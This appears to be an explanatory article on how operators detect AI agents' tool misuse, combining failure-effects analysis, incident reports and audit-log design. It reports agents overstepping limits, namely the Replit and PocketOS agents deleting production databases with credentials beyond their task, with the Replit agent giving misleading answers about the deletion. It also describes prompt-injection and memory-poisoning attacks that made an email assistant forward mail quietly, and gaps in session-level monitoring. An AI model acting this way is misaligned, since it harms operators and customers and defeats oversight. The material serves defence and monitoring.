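# Detecting tool misuse by AI agents: failure effects, audit evidence and monitoring

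## Tool misuse, failure modes and failure effects

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. These tools let it act on real systems, for example by querying a database, sending email, issuing payments or running commands on a computer. Agents sometimes misuse them by deleting records that a business still needs, paying people who have no claim to the money, or emailing a customer list to a stranger. The operators who run the agent then have to find out what happened. Often nothing alerts them, because each tool worked as designed, so no program crashed and no login failed.

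The methods for finding such misuse come from two older fields. Computer security supplies logs, alerts and the practice of investigating incidents. Reliability engineering supplies a vocabulary for the ways a part can fail and the effects of each failure.

The example throughout is an invented online shop. Its customer-service agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, issue a refund of up to 200 euros without approval, send an email, and export customer records. The agent handles 2,000 sessions a day with about ten tool calls each, for a total of about 20,000 calls. An employee who spent ten seconds on each call would need more than 55 hours to read one day's calls.

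### How a tool call works

A language model can only produce output such as text, so developers describe each tool in the model's input, giving its name, purpose and arguments. The model writes a request in the agreed format, and the surrounding software, called the harness, carries it out. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that design and print high-powered rockets, likewise explains that the model cannot execute code, so the surrounding program parses its response, runs the function and returns the answer as further context.

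In the shop, one refund takes four steps:

1. The model writes a request: refund 80 euros on order 4471.
2. The harness reads the request and sends it to the payment system under a credential, here a key that belongs to the shop.
3. The payment system transfers the money and records a refund, or it refuses and reports an error.
4. The harness returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step accordingly.

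The credential in step 2 is a large part of why misuse is hard to see from outside. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network access and privileges that an agent inherits from the environment in which it runs. The payment system checks only the shop's key, and a refund the customer deserved arrives with the same valid key as one that a fraudster talked the agent into. The paper also describes agents whose tools can do more than the task requires, and attributes the mismatch to coarse tool interfaces and deployment choices. The shop's export tool fits this description because it can export every customer's record when a support conversation needs only one.

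Steps 3 and 4 carry a different risk. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets software report a failure to the model by marking the result as an error. The model may then try again. If the payment system had completed the refund and only its reply was lost, the second attempt pays the customer twice.

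### What counts as tool misuse

The usual reference for the term is the Top 10 for agentic applications, released in December 2025 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a nonprofit-backed community that publishes free security guidance. OWASP drew up the list with more than 100 experts and practitioners, and entry ASI02 is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, classifies a case under this entry when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its privileges. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* attributes such misuse to unsafe chaining of tools, ambiguous instructions and manipulated tool outputs. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, cite an incident involving Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as the real case behind the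 entry.

The phrase about privileges matters most for detection because an agent that misuses a tool it has permission to use leaves a series of successful calls, rather than the failed logins left by an intruder who guesses passwords.

OWASP's list also separates failures by how they arise, with separate entries for hijacked goals, abused credentials and "rogue agents". These categories overlap, and the registry allows several codes for one incident. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, classes a well-known case under rogue agents, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. An operator who finds the database empty does not yet know which entry applies. A broader definition therefore works better for detection, where tool misuse is any use of an available tool that the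 operator did not intend or authorise, whatever the cause. Three causes account for much of it.

An outsider can plant instructions in the customer emails, web pages and tool results that an agent reads. The model receives this text in the same input as its legitimate instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a vendor's commentary, treats it as a frequent trigger of tool misuse. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts commands in ordinary language, such as "clean up old items and summarise them". An attacker's text leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent then deletes those records and emails the summary and the affected data outside the organisation, using only tool calls it has permission to make.

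The agent can also act on a mistaken assumption. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a test with deliberately unclear user instructions. When a required detail was missing, models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the real one. The test dates from 2024, and newer models may ask more often. In the shop, a customer writes that "my order" never came, and the agent refunds the most recent of her three orders, which is the wrong one.

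The remaining cause is an unintended route to the assigned goal. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, an April 2025 Microsoft whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes a hypothetical agent whose job is to add new entries to a database. When storage runs low, the agent deletes all the existing entries to make room and continues adding new ones. This failure needs no attacker or factual error, because the goal left out something that the people who set it took for granted.

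Only planted instructions involve an adversary, so an operator who searches only for signs of attack will miss the agent's wrong guesses and shortcuts, even where they do more harm.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis is a standard way for engineers to work through possible failures before they happen. The US military set it out in a 1949 procedure, MIL-P-1629, and the space and car industries later adopted it. The current international standard is IEC 60812:2018.

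The analysts take each part of a system in turn and ask how it could fail. Each answer fills one row of a worksheet. The *cause* is the reason for the failure, and the *failure mode* is the way in which the part goes wrong. The *local effect* is what changes at the part itself, while the *end effect* is what the whole system or its users suffer. The row also records the *means of detection*, by which somebody would notice. Many worksheets add a score for severity. Four rows for the shop might read:

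| Cause | Failure mode | Local effect | End effect | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's email contains hidden instructions | The agent exports all customer records and emails them to an outside address | A very large export; a message to an unknown recipient | Strangers hold the customers' addresses | Size of the export; recipient missing from the customer list |
| A customer gives no order number | The agent guesses and refunds the wrong order | A refund on an order without a complaint | The customer gets the wrong amount, and her claim stays open | Her second complaint |
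| The agent's instructions stress closing complaints quickly | The agent refunds without checking delivery | Refunds with no order lookup before them | The shop pays for parcels that arrived | Share of refunds without a lookup |
| The payment system's reply goes missing | The agent issues the refund again | Two refunds on one order | The shop loses the second payment | Comparison of refunds with orders |

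Local effects appear sooner than end effects, and in different places. If an agent refunds an order twice, both refunds appear in the payment records within seconds, but the loss may go unnoticed until an accountant closes the month. Stolen addresses may lead to fraud against customers who never connect it with the shop. An operator who wants to detect misuse early therefore has to look for local effects.

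The method considers failures one at a time, which is a known weakness. This works for a fault like a sticking valve, but agents often do harm through a combination of calls, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* stresses that each call may be safe by itself. For example, looking up an order and sending an email are each harmless, but emailing the order details to the wrong person leaks data. The analysis has no row for this leak unless the analyst thinks to add one.

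### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

Bryan and colleagues at Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, applied this kind of analysis to AI agents in general. Microsoft says the team catalogued failures from its internal tests, checked the catalogue with other groups in the company, and interviewed outside practitioners. The whitepaper's overview lists 27 failure modes. It sorts them by whether they threaten security (the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the system) or safety (harm to users or society), and by whether they are new with agents or already known from other AI systems.

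The whitepaper lists eight effects separately from the modes. The shop examples below are additions.

| Effect | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misalignment | The agent pursues an aim that its user or maker did not want | It refunds to end conversations |
| Agent action abuse | An attacker uses the agent's ability to act | A fraudster obtains the customer export |
| Agent denial of service | The agent can no longer do its job | It repeats a failing lookup and answers nobody |
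| Incorrect decision-making | Flawed information or reasoning leads a person or the system to a wrong decision | Managers drop a good product because of false refunds |
| User trust erosion | People lose confidence in a system or organisation | Customers stop using the chat |
| Impact outside the intended environment | The agent affects something beyond its set boundaries | It emails a supplier |
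| User harm | A user suffers physical, psychological or other harm | A violent former partner learns a customer's address |
| Knowledge loss | People or organisations lose knowledge or skills | No employee can settle a refund dispute by hand |

Some of these effects follow much more directly from the tool call than others. Misalignment describes how the agent behaves, and an investigator could see it in the record of one session. Erosion of trust may take months and has many possible causes besides tool misuse.

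The whitepaper classes six security failure modes as new, including the takeover of an existing agent, the insertion of a malicious one, and a jailbreak (text that defeats a model's safeguards) assembled across several agents. It lists the same six possible effects for each mode: misalignment, action abuse, user harm, loss of trust, wrong decisions and denial of service. An operator who observes one of these effects therefore learns almost nothing about which of the six modes caused it.

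The entries also have no field for how a failure would be detected, which is the last column of the engineers' worksheet. They cover only the failure mode, its impact, its effects, the systems at risk and a sample scenario. The whitepaper does include general advice to developers to design logs that allow timely detection.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven modes after a year of red-team attacks on deployed agents. Four concern attacks through an agent's surroundings: compromised plugins and other supplied components, abuse of MCP and plugin protocols, false claims of identity or rank between agents, and images or screen elements that mislead agents that operate graphical interfaces. Goal hijacking covers instructions that look like part of the task but quietly redirect it. In capability disclosure, an agent reveals its tools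 and rules to an attacker. The seventh, session context contamination, bears most directly on detection, because an adversary introduces something early in a session that biases the agent's later steps without any single step triggering a safety control.

In the shop, for example, a customer might mention in passing that the company compensates late parcels at double the delivery fee. Without checking this, the agent some messages later refunds 15 euros, then 30 for a second parcel, then 120 for "the same problem last year". Each refund is below the 200-euro limit and comes with a reason, so only someone who reads the whole session can see that all three depend on one unverified claim.

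Microsoft found this kind of slow escalation highly effective and difficult to detect. No single input or step was clearly abnormal by itself, so detecting the escalation required analysing behaviour across the full session, which most of the systems did not do. The announcement is good evidence that this gap exists in deployed systems, but it doesn't show how often anyone exploits it, because skilled testers produced the cases on purpose and the frequencies are given in words, without counts.

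### How modes and effects match up

One failure mode can have several effects. When the shop's agent repeats a refund after a lost reply, the company loses 80 euros, its accounts no longer match its orders, and an employee has to spend time answering the customer, who writes in confused by the two payments. Three departments may each notice a problem without suspecting the agent. Such repetition is common when tools fail. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites a benchmark that injects faults such as timeouts and silent data corruption into agents' tasks, in which up to 22.2 percent of trials contained three or more calls in a row to the same tool.

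Several failure modes can also produce the same effect. A 200-euro refund to a customer who was not entitled to it looks the same in the payment records whether the agent followed planted instructions, guessed an order number or issued the refund to close a complaint. A human employee with access to the same system could also have made that entry.

Some failure modes have no harmful effect. Suppose planted text makes the agent export every customer record and email the file to an outsider, but the mail server rejects the attachment because it is too large, so no data leaves the company. Safety engineers call this a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation authorities have collected reports of near misses for decades because the same failure may cause harm on another flight.

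In an experiment described in Microsoft's 2025 whitepaper, Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it a memory that it could read and write. They sent it an email telling it to store an instruction to forward correspondence about internal code to an outside address. When ten later emails concerned such code, the assistant forwarded four. It did not forward the other six, only because it had not checked its memory before replying. The researchers then changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory, an improvement that any developer might make, and the attack's success rate rose above 80 percent. Ten emails are a small sample, but the mechanism is clear. The assistant was already compromised when it sent the six harmless replies, and an operator who looked only for leaked mail would have counted them as normal.

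In the same experiment, the wording of the stored instruction affected how visible the forwarding was. When the instruction told the assistant to forward the emails, the assistant often mentioned this in its reply, where the recipient could spot it. When the instruction added the word "quietly", the assistant answered the sender normally and forwarded the thread in a separate message. Its work on unrelated emails did not noticeably change, so a general quality check would not have detected the forwarding.

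### From the effect back to the mode

The worksheet runs from cause to effect, but an operator usually has to work backward from a complaint or an odd entry to the mode that produced it, and several modes will fit. As an invented example, suppose the shop pays 80 unjustified refunds a month, of which 60 come from wrong order numbers, 15 from closing complaints hastily and 5 from planted instructions. The chance that any one of them is an attack is then about 6 percent (5 in 80). Suppose also that 4 of the 5 refunds from planted instructions are for the full 200 euros, as are 3 of the 60 from wrong order numbers and 3 of the 15 from hasty closing. Four of the ten 200-euro refunds are then attacks, so knowing the amount raises the probability of an attack from 6 to 40 percent, though an innocent mistake is still more likely.

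To trace the cause of a failure, the operator needs evidence from before the effect: what the customer wrote, what the agent looked up and what request it sent. The agent's own explanation is a weak substitute, as the misleading answers in the Replit case showed. Even with a complete record of the agent's requests and results, an investigator can wrongly blame the model. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines calls that change on the way from the model to the system that executes them. The paper tested an existing method in which a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the step at fault. On a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, that method reached at most 0.04. The paper's own procedure, which compares what the model intended with what was executed, reached 0.77. In the shop, the model may have requested a refund of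 18 euros that was executed as 180, and only a comparison of the model's original request with the executed one would show the change.

This reasoning starts with a complaint or loss, so it never covers near misses. The rejected customer export is recorded in the agent's requests and the mail server's error, but an operator will find those records only by searching for exports of that size without waiting for someone to report harm.

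## Listing the effects each tool can have

Before an operator can search for a harmful export that nobody has complained about, they need to work out that the agent could make one and where it would leave evidence. They can do this without waiting for an incident by listing, for each tool, the effects that a person or a program could observe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis to AI along these lines, connecting each failure mode with its typical causes, observable signals and controls.

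### From permissions to effects

The list should start from the credential each tool uses, because a tool's description covers only what its developers intended. The shop's developers told the model that the refund tool can pay back up to 200 euros. The tool's key may also permit larger refunds, payments to new accounts and changes to the shop's bank details. If only the harness enforces the 200-euro limit, a bug in the harness can remove it. The operator therefore copies the key's permissions from the payment provider's settings and tries them in a test account to see which operations the provider refuses.

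The list should also include credentials that the agent wasn't given but can reach, such as a password in a settings file. The shop's agent has no tool for opening files, so this adds little to its list. But a coding agent with a command line can open nearly every file on its computer, so its real permissions may go far beyond the tools its developers described.

For each operation that a credential permits, the operator then asks:

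1. What would change?
2. Where would the change show?
3. Who would notice first?
4. How soon?
5. Could anyone reverse it, and until when?

The tool description for the shop's mail account mentions only sending, but on many mail systems the same login can also create a rule that forwards incoming mail to another address. A list based only on the description would miss this effect. Creating the rule changes one line in the account's settings, and nothing else happens until the next customer writes in and a copy of her message leaves the company. The rule would go unnoticed until an administrator happened to open the settings, perhaps a year later. Deleting it takes seconds but doesn't recover the copies already sent.

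Listing effects one tool at a time misses the harmful combinations of calls described earlier. The shop's four tools make only six pairs, so it can check them all, looking above all for a tool that reads private data paired with one that sends something out, such as exporting records and sending an email. Forty tools make 780 pairs, so the operator would first have to identify which tools read private data and which send something out.

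### Classes of effect

Loss of service is usually the easiest effect to notice. If the agent floods the order system with repeated lookups, waiting customers and employees who use the same system notice the problem within minutes, though they may blame the network.

People notice deleted data when they next need it. They notice missing current orders within minutes, missing old invoices perhaps at the next tax audit, and a missing backup when they try to restore it. Fortune (2025) reported that the Replit agent deleted a production database in July 2025, removing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to production systems. A freeze makes detection simple because every change during it is wrong, whatever the reason. Altered data is harder to notice than missing data. An order with a new delivery address still looks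 complete, and the shop learns of the change when the customer asks where her parcel is.

Disclosure leaves the source unchanged because reading a record only copies it. After an export of every customer record, the database holds the same rows and values, so comparing it with yesterday's copy does not reveal the export. The evidence is in the log of who read what, in the traffic that left the network, and with whoever received the data. Many databases do not log reads unless an administrator turns this on. Some operators add decoy records so they can detect a stolen copy when someone uses it.

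*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) shows that disclosure can go unnoticed for hours even at a technology company. An outside attacker broke into the hosting company Railway at 07:28 UTC on 20 October 2026, and its engineers became aware of the intruder at 13:58, six and a half hours later. The attacker obtained and decrypted customer variables, the settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys. The company says the breach affected at most 1.85 percent of its workspaces, or about 100,000.

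Spending shows in a balance or on a bill, but only large amounts stand out. Suppose one in ten of the shop's sessions ends in a refund, or about 6,000 refunds a month. The 80 unjustified refunds from the earlier example would then be 1.3 percent of the total, well within normal monthly variation. Similarly, if an agent repeats a task all night, the shop may discover the charges for the model only when the invoice arrives.

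When an agent sends a message to an outsider, the recipient sees it right away but may have no reason to report it. If the agent promises a free replacement that the shop never offers, the customer takes this as good service. The shop finds out when she asks for the replacement.

New accounts and access rights harm nobody until someone uses them, so they can go unnoticed for a long time. They also remain after the session ends, so an extra administrator account will still work even if the shop shuts down the agent and replaces the model. Some systems email the owner when a new account appears, but an agent that also manages the owner's mailbox could delete the message.

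Plausible but wrong records are the hardest to notice, because nothing is missing and every field has a valid value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested whether agents notice such errors themselves by making tools fail in different ways. Agents treated explicit error messages as a sign of trouble in 91.3 percent of 936 trials, but did so for plausible wrong values in only 58.8 percent of 374 (uncertainty range about 46 to 71 percent). Agents also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8 percent may reflect general suspicion. They detected the three explicit errors (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) at nearly identical rates, even though each required a different next step.

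An agent that accepts a wrong value can carry it into the next system. If the order system returns a price of 49 euros for an item that cost 94, the agent refunds 49 euros, and the payment records are then wrong too. The mistake is harder to find because those records match the price the agent received.

### The shop's effects table

The rows below give two failure modes for each of the shop's tools. The delays are rough guesses for a shop that does no special monitoring.

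| Tool | Failure mode | Immediate effect | Later effect | Where it shows | First observer | Likely delay | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | The agent opens another customer's order and quotes it in the chat | A stranger learns a name and address | A complaint to the data protection authority | Order system's access log; chat transcript | The customer who reads the reply | Minutes, if she reports it | No |
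| Look up an order | The agent repeats a failing lookup | The order system slows down | Customers leave without an answer | Number of lookups per session | Customers waiting in the chat | Minutes | Yes, by ending the session |
| Issue a refund | The agent refunds the wrong order | A payment on an order without a complaint | The real claim stays open | Payment records | The customer with the open claim | Days | Partly, if the recipient pays it back |
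| Issue a refund | A fraudster obtains several refunds just below the limit | The shop's balance falls | The fraudster returns under other names | Payment records, sorted by customer | The accountant | Up to a month | Rarely |
| Send an email | The agent uses a wrong address | A stranger has the order details | The customer never gets her answer | Sent mail | The recipient | Hours, or never | No |
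| Send an email | The agent promises compensation that the shop does not offer | The customer holds a written promise | A dispute over the promise | Sent mail | The employee who handles her claim | Weeks | Partly; the shop may have to honour it |
| Export customer records | The agent exports everyone to answer a question about one customer, and the file stays in a shared folder | A second copy of all records | Anyone with access to the folder can take it | Export log; the folder | Whoever next tidies the folder | Months | Yes, until somebody copies the file |
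| Export customer records | The agent exports everyone and emails the file to an outsider | Strangers hold all the records | Fraud against customers | Export log; sent mail | The defrauded customers | Months, or never | No |

In five of the eight rows, a customer or a stranger is the first to notice the effect. The shop could find evidence of all eight effects in its own systems or its suppliers', often within seconds of the tool call, but detection is delayed because nobody looks there. Checking the sent mail alone would cover three rows, including the worst one.

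The last two columns are best read together, because faster detection helps most when an effect can be reversed only for a limited time, as with the exported file in the shared folder. If an employee finds the file and deletes it the same afternoon, the shop has had a near miss. Once a file has been emailed to an outsider, detection can only help the shop prevent a repeat and warn its customers, so the shop has good reason to hold such emails until a person approves them.

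### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Crane, posted on X the next day. PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, gave its version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by an employee, Abdelwahab. Neither account is neutral, because Crane blamed Railway and the maker of the agent and had contacted lawyers, while Railway had a product to defend.

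According to Crane, the agent was running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. It searched for a token, a key that programs use to log in, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request that, Crane says, deleted the production data in nine seconds.

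Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of volumes. A list of effects based on the token's permissions would have included the loss of the whole database, while one based on its purpose would have contained little more than a broken web address. Abdelwahab agrees that the token was too broad, and writes that it had access to everything in the account, the widest of Railway's four levels. The two disagree about whose fault this was. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation or environment. Abdelwahab says a suitable narrower token existed, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

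Both accounts also agree that the deletion took effect at once. On Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems, users could undo a deletion for 48 hours. The agent used an older programming interface that had no such undo period. An operator who had tested only the dashboard would therefore have entered the wrong answer in the last column.

The accounts differ most on the backups. Crane reports that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, that they disappeared with it, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also had separate offsite copies for disasters. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces a message dated 27 April in which Crane says that Railway recovered the data. *'Rogue'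 AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive told ABC News his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane's post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, complains that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, so he had no way to know during that time whether the backups were lost or only hidden.

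The effects reached different people at different times. PocketOS evidently noticed the deletion almost immediately, since Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The rental firms felt the effects on Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect cars and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, a payment company, which were all stored in systems the deletion did not touch.

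Crane's first repair caused a less visible problem. After he restored the three-month-old backup, PocketOS's newest customers were missing from its database, but Stripe kept billing them. Each system looked normal by itself. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks, but he wrote this before Railway recovered the rest of the data, which may have shortened the work. He also published the agent's written explanation of its actions, but the request and the surviving records are better evidence.

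Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups as well. An effects list made before that change would now be out of date, though the tool has become safer. A supplier could also make a tool riskier by adding a permission or removing a delay, so the operator needs to list the effects again whenever a supplier changes how a tool works.

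### Ranking the effects

Even four tools can produce dozens of rows, and the shop cannot watch for all of them equally well. Engineers traditionally rate each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019), a set of slides on the car industry's current method, uses a severity of 10 for the gravest effect and an occurrence of 10 for a cause that arises extremely often. The detection scale seems to run backward, because 10 means the failure is very hard to detect.

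The severity of an effect depends on who it harms. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from VDA QMC, the German car industry's quality centre, explains that manufacturers now rate the effect on their own plant, on the plant that receives the part and on the end user. The shop could likewise rate the effect on itself, its suppliers and its customers, and keep the highest rating. Emailing a customer's address to the wrong person does the shop almost no harm that day, but it may put the customer in danger if the recipient is a violent former partner.

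A language model can draft such ratings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) used one to read agents' traces, score each error's severity from 0 to 10 and explain the score. But the model receives only the conversation and the agent's actions, so it can miss harm that depends on other facts, such as who reads a misdirected email.

The older method multiplies the three ratings into a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000 and ranks failures by it, highest first. Suppose the shop gives the emailed customer list a severity of 10, an occurrence of 1 and a detection rating of 5, for a product of 50. Misspelt names in emails get 2, 5 and 6, for a product of 60, so the shop would deal with the spelling before the leak.

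The arithmetic fails because the ratings are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times as bad. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a risk analysis for radiation treatment, raises this problem with its own scoring method and adds that the product can mislead when severity is high and occurrence is low. An example with invented costs shows how far off the product can be. If 50 misspelt names a month cost the shop a euro each in goodwill, it loses 50 euros a month. If a leak costs 500,000 euros and happens once in ten years, the average loss is about 4,200 euros a month, more than 80 times as much.

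The detection rating causes a separate problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that better detection can greatly reduce the product without reducing the hazard. If the shop installs an alert that sounds whenever a customer list has left the company, the detection rating might fall from 5 to 1 and the product from 50 to 10, even though the strangers would still have the list.

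In June 2019, the American car-industry association AIAG and its German counterpart published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings with a table of *action priorities* (AIAG, 2019). The table assigns each of the 1,000 combinations of ratings a high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity and least to detection. A high priority obliges the team to improve its controls or document why the present ones are good enough. In *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, Barsalou (2022) compares ratings of 10, 6 and 2 with ratings of 2, 6 and 10. Both products are 120, but the first combination now gets a high priority and the second a low one. He also simulated 10,000 combinations and found that the new method saves work only for teams that act on high priorities alone. Teams that also act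 on medium priorities have as many actions as under the older method with a threshold of 100.

The table still gives the shop's leak a low priority, the same as the misspelt names. In the copy in *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, by the software company Relyence, every failure with an occurrence of 1 gets a low priority, even at a severity of 10. The leak would be a medium priority with an occurrence of 2 and a high one with 4, so the result depends on a number that the shop has to guess.

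A clean record is weak support for guessing 1. The agent handles 60,000 sessions in 30 days. If none of them leaked the customer list, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 20,000, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. At 2,000 sessions a day, that is one leak every ten days on average. The rule also assumes that the shop would have noticed any leak, and the shop's effects table gives it little reason to believe that.

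The older method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings (Quality Digest, 2020). The shop can keep that rule alongside the new table, which puts the emailed customer list near the top without anyone having to guess how often that failure will happen.

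## Recording evidence of what an agent did

The effects table lists where each kind of misuse would appear, such as payment records or sent mail. An operator can check these places only if some system made a record at the time, and the record is only as reliable as the software that wrote it.

A tool call can leave evidence in three places. The harness keeps the agent's trace, a step-by-step record of one run's inputs, tool calls and results. The service the agent called, such as a payment system, keeps its own log. The harness's computer and network can also record which programs ran and which addresses they contacted.

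### One refund in three sets of records

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken, and the agent refunds 80 euros on order 4471. The trace contains her message, the order lookup, the model's refund request at 10:02:14 and the result, "refund R-902 completed". The payment system's log records refund R-902 for 80 euros at 10:02:15, made with the shop's key. The network records show that the harness opened an encrypted connection to the payment system at 10:02:14, sent two kilobytes and received one.

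| Record | Written by | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | The harness | What the model read and requested, if the harness recorded it accurately | That the money moved; that the trace is complete |
| Service log | The payment system | That a refund of 80 euros went through under the shop's key | Why it happened; who used the key |
| Operating-system and network records | The computer and network equipment | That a program ran and contacted an address at a given time | What an encrypted request contained |

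In the earlier example of an 18-euro request executed as 180, the trace and the payment log would show different amounts, while the network records would look normal. Network records matter more for an agent with a command line. A coding agent's trace may show only that it started a script, but the script can contact ten other systems without another tool call. The operating system's records of started programs and the network records of connections would show that activity.

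The harness can connect the records by creating an identifier for each call and passing it to the payment system, which stores it with the refund. Without an identifier, an investigator has to match entries by time and amount. The shop issues about 200 refunds a day, so two refunds of 80 euros will sometimes fall within the same few minutes. If the two systems' clocks also differ, the investigator may match a call to the wrong refund.

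In many deployments, the only record of what an agent did is the trace, and only the harness writes it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, which the framework wrote, and the other 13 kept no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16, but no person checked this particular finding.

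The same researchers also found a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent three, the harness refused the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the refusal. Refusals for this reason or for an invalid argument affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, so they did no damage, but an operator needs a record of them to find near misses. Across 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

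### What a useful record contains

The shop's record of the refund could have the following fields.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run and agent | Session 88213; support agent, version 14; model version | Which conversation and configuration produced the call? |
| Person | Customer C-310, logged in | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Credential | Key number 7, without the key itself | Which permissions did the call have? |
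| Tool and version | Issue a refund, version 3.2 | What could the tool do that day? |
| Full arguments | Order 4471; 80 euros; original card | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Result | Completed; refund R-902 | What did the service report back? |
| Approval | None needed below 200 euros | Who allowed it, and what did they allow? |
| Time | 10:02:14.310 UTC | What came before and after? |
| Preceding content | Links to the customer's message and the lookup result | What could have led the agent to do this? |

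The person field should also include how the shop established the person's identity. If she only typed a name into the chat, the record is evidence only that somebody used that name.

A record without full arguments has little value for detecting misuse. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found this gap in a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but omit arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet this minimum and show that the agent sent an email, but not whether it went to a customer or a stranger.

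A log should also record tool-call arguments in a form that somebody can understand later. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested monitoring rules on recorded runs in which agents used a web browser. The records identified each click by the number of the page element but left out the button's text. The rules missed two clicks that they should have selected for inspection, because an element number doesn't show what the agent clicked.

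An approval needs the same detail. Zhao describes an invented case in which a company's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation from an employee, and the email went out. But the company's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, had no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. The policy required an approval that named the recipient and the exact file, so the employee could not approve one document and have the agent send another. Even a perfect record of the approval would not show whether the employee understood what they were approving.

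The preceding content is the field most likely to reveal planted instructions. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend logging the original prompts, the documents that the system retrieved and the outputs of its tools. They would also record each document's source and a fingerprint of its text, so that an investigator can tell whether anyone has edited it since. They would log where each tool output appeared in the model's input, because models may give more weight to text near the end. This position paper bases its advice on an analysis of attacks and does not measure how many attacks such logs would expose.

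### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The shop can use an existing format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names for the data programs emit about their own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describe a record, called a span, for each tool execution. The only field they always require is the kind of operation. They also require an error type if the call fails, and they recommend the tool's name, description and type, and the call's identifier.

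The tool record includes arguments and results only if the operator turns them on. With only the required and recommended fields, the shop would learn that its agent issued a refund at 10:02:14, but not the amount or the order. The record also has no dedicated field for the credential, the person or the approval. By default, the conventions also leave out the model's instructions and messages, because these can be large, sensitive or subject to regulation. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, the conventions recommend storing this content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

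These defaults suit developers who want to find slow or failing steps. Developers often keep only a sample of spans to save money, and one in ten is enough to estimate an average response time. But that setting would discard the records of nine refunds in ten, which an investigator might need, so the shop needs to keep the spans for every call that pays money, sends data out or changes a record.

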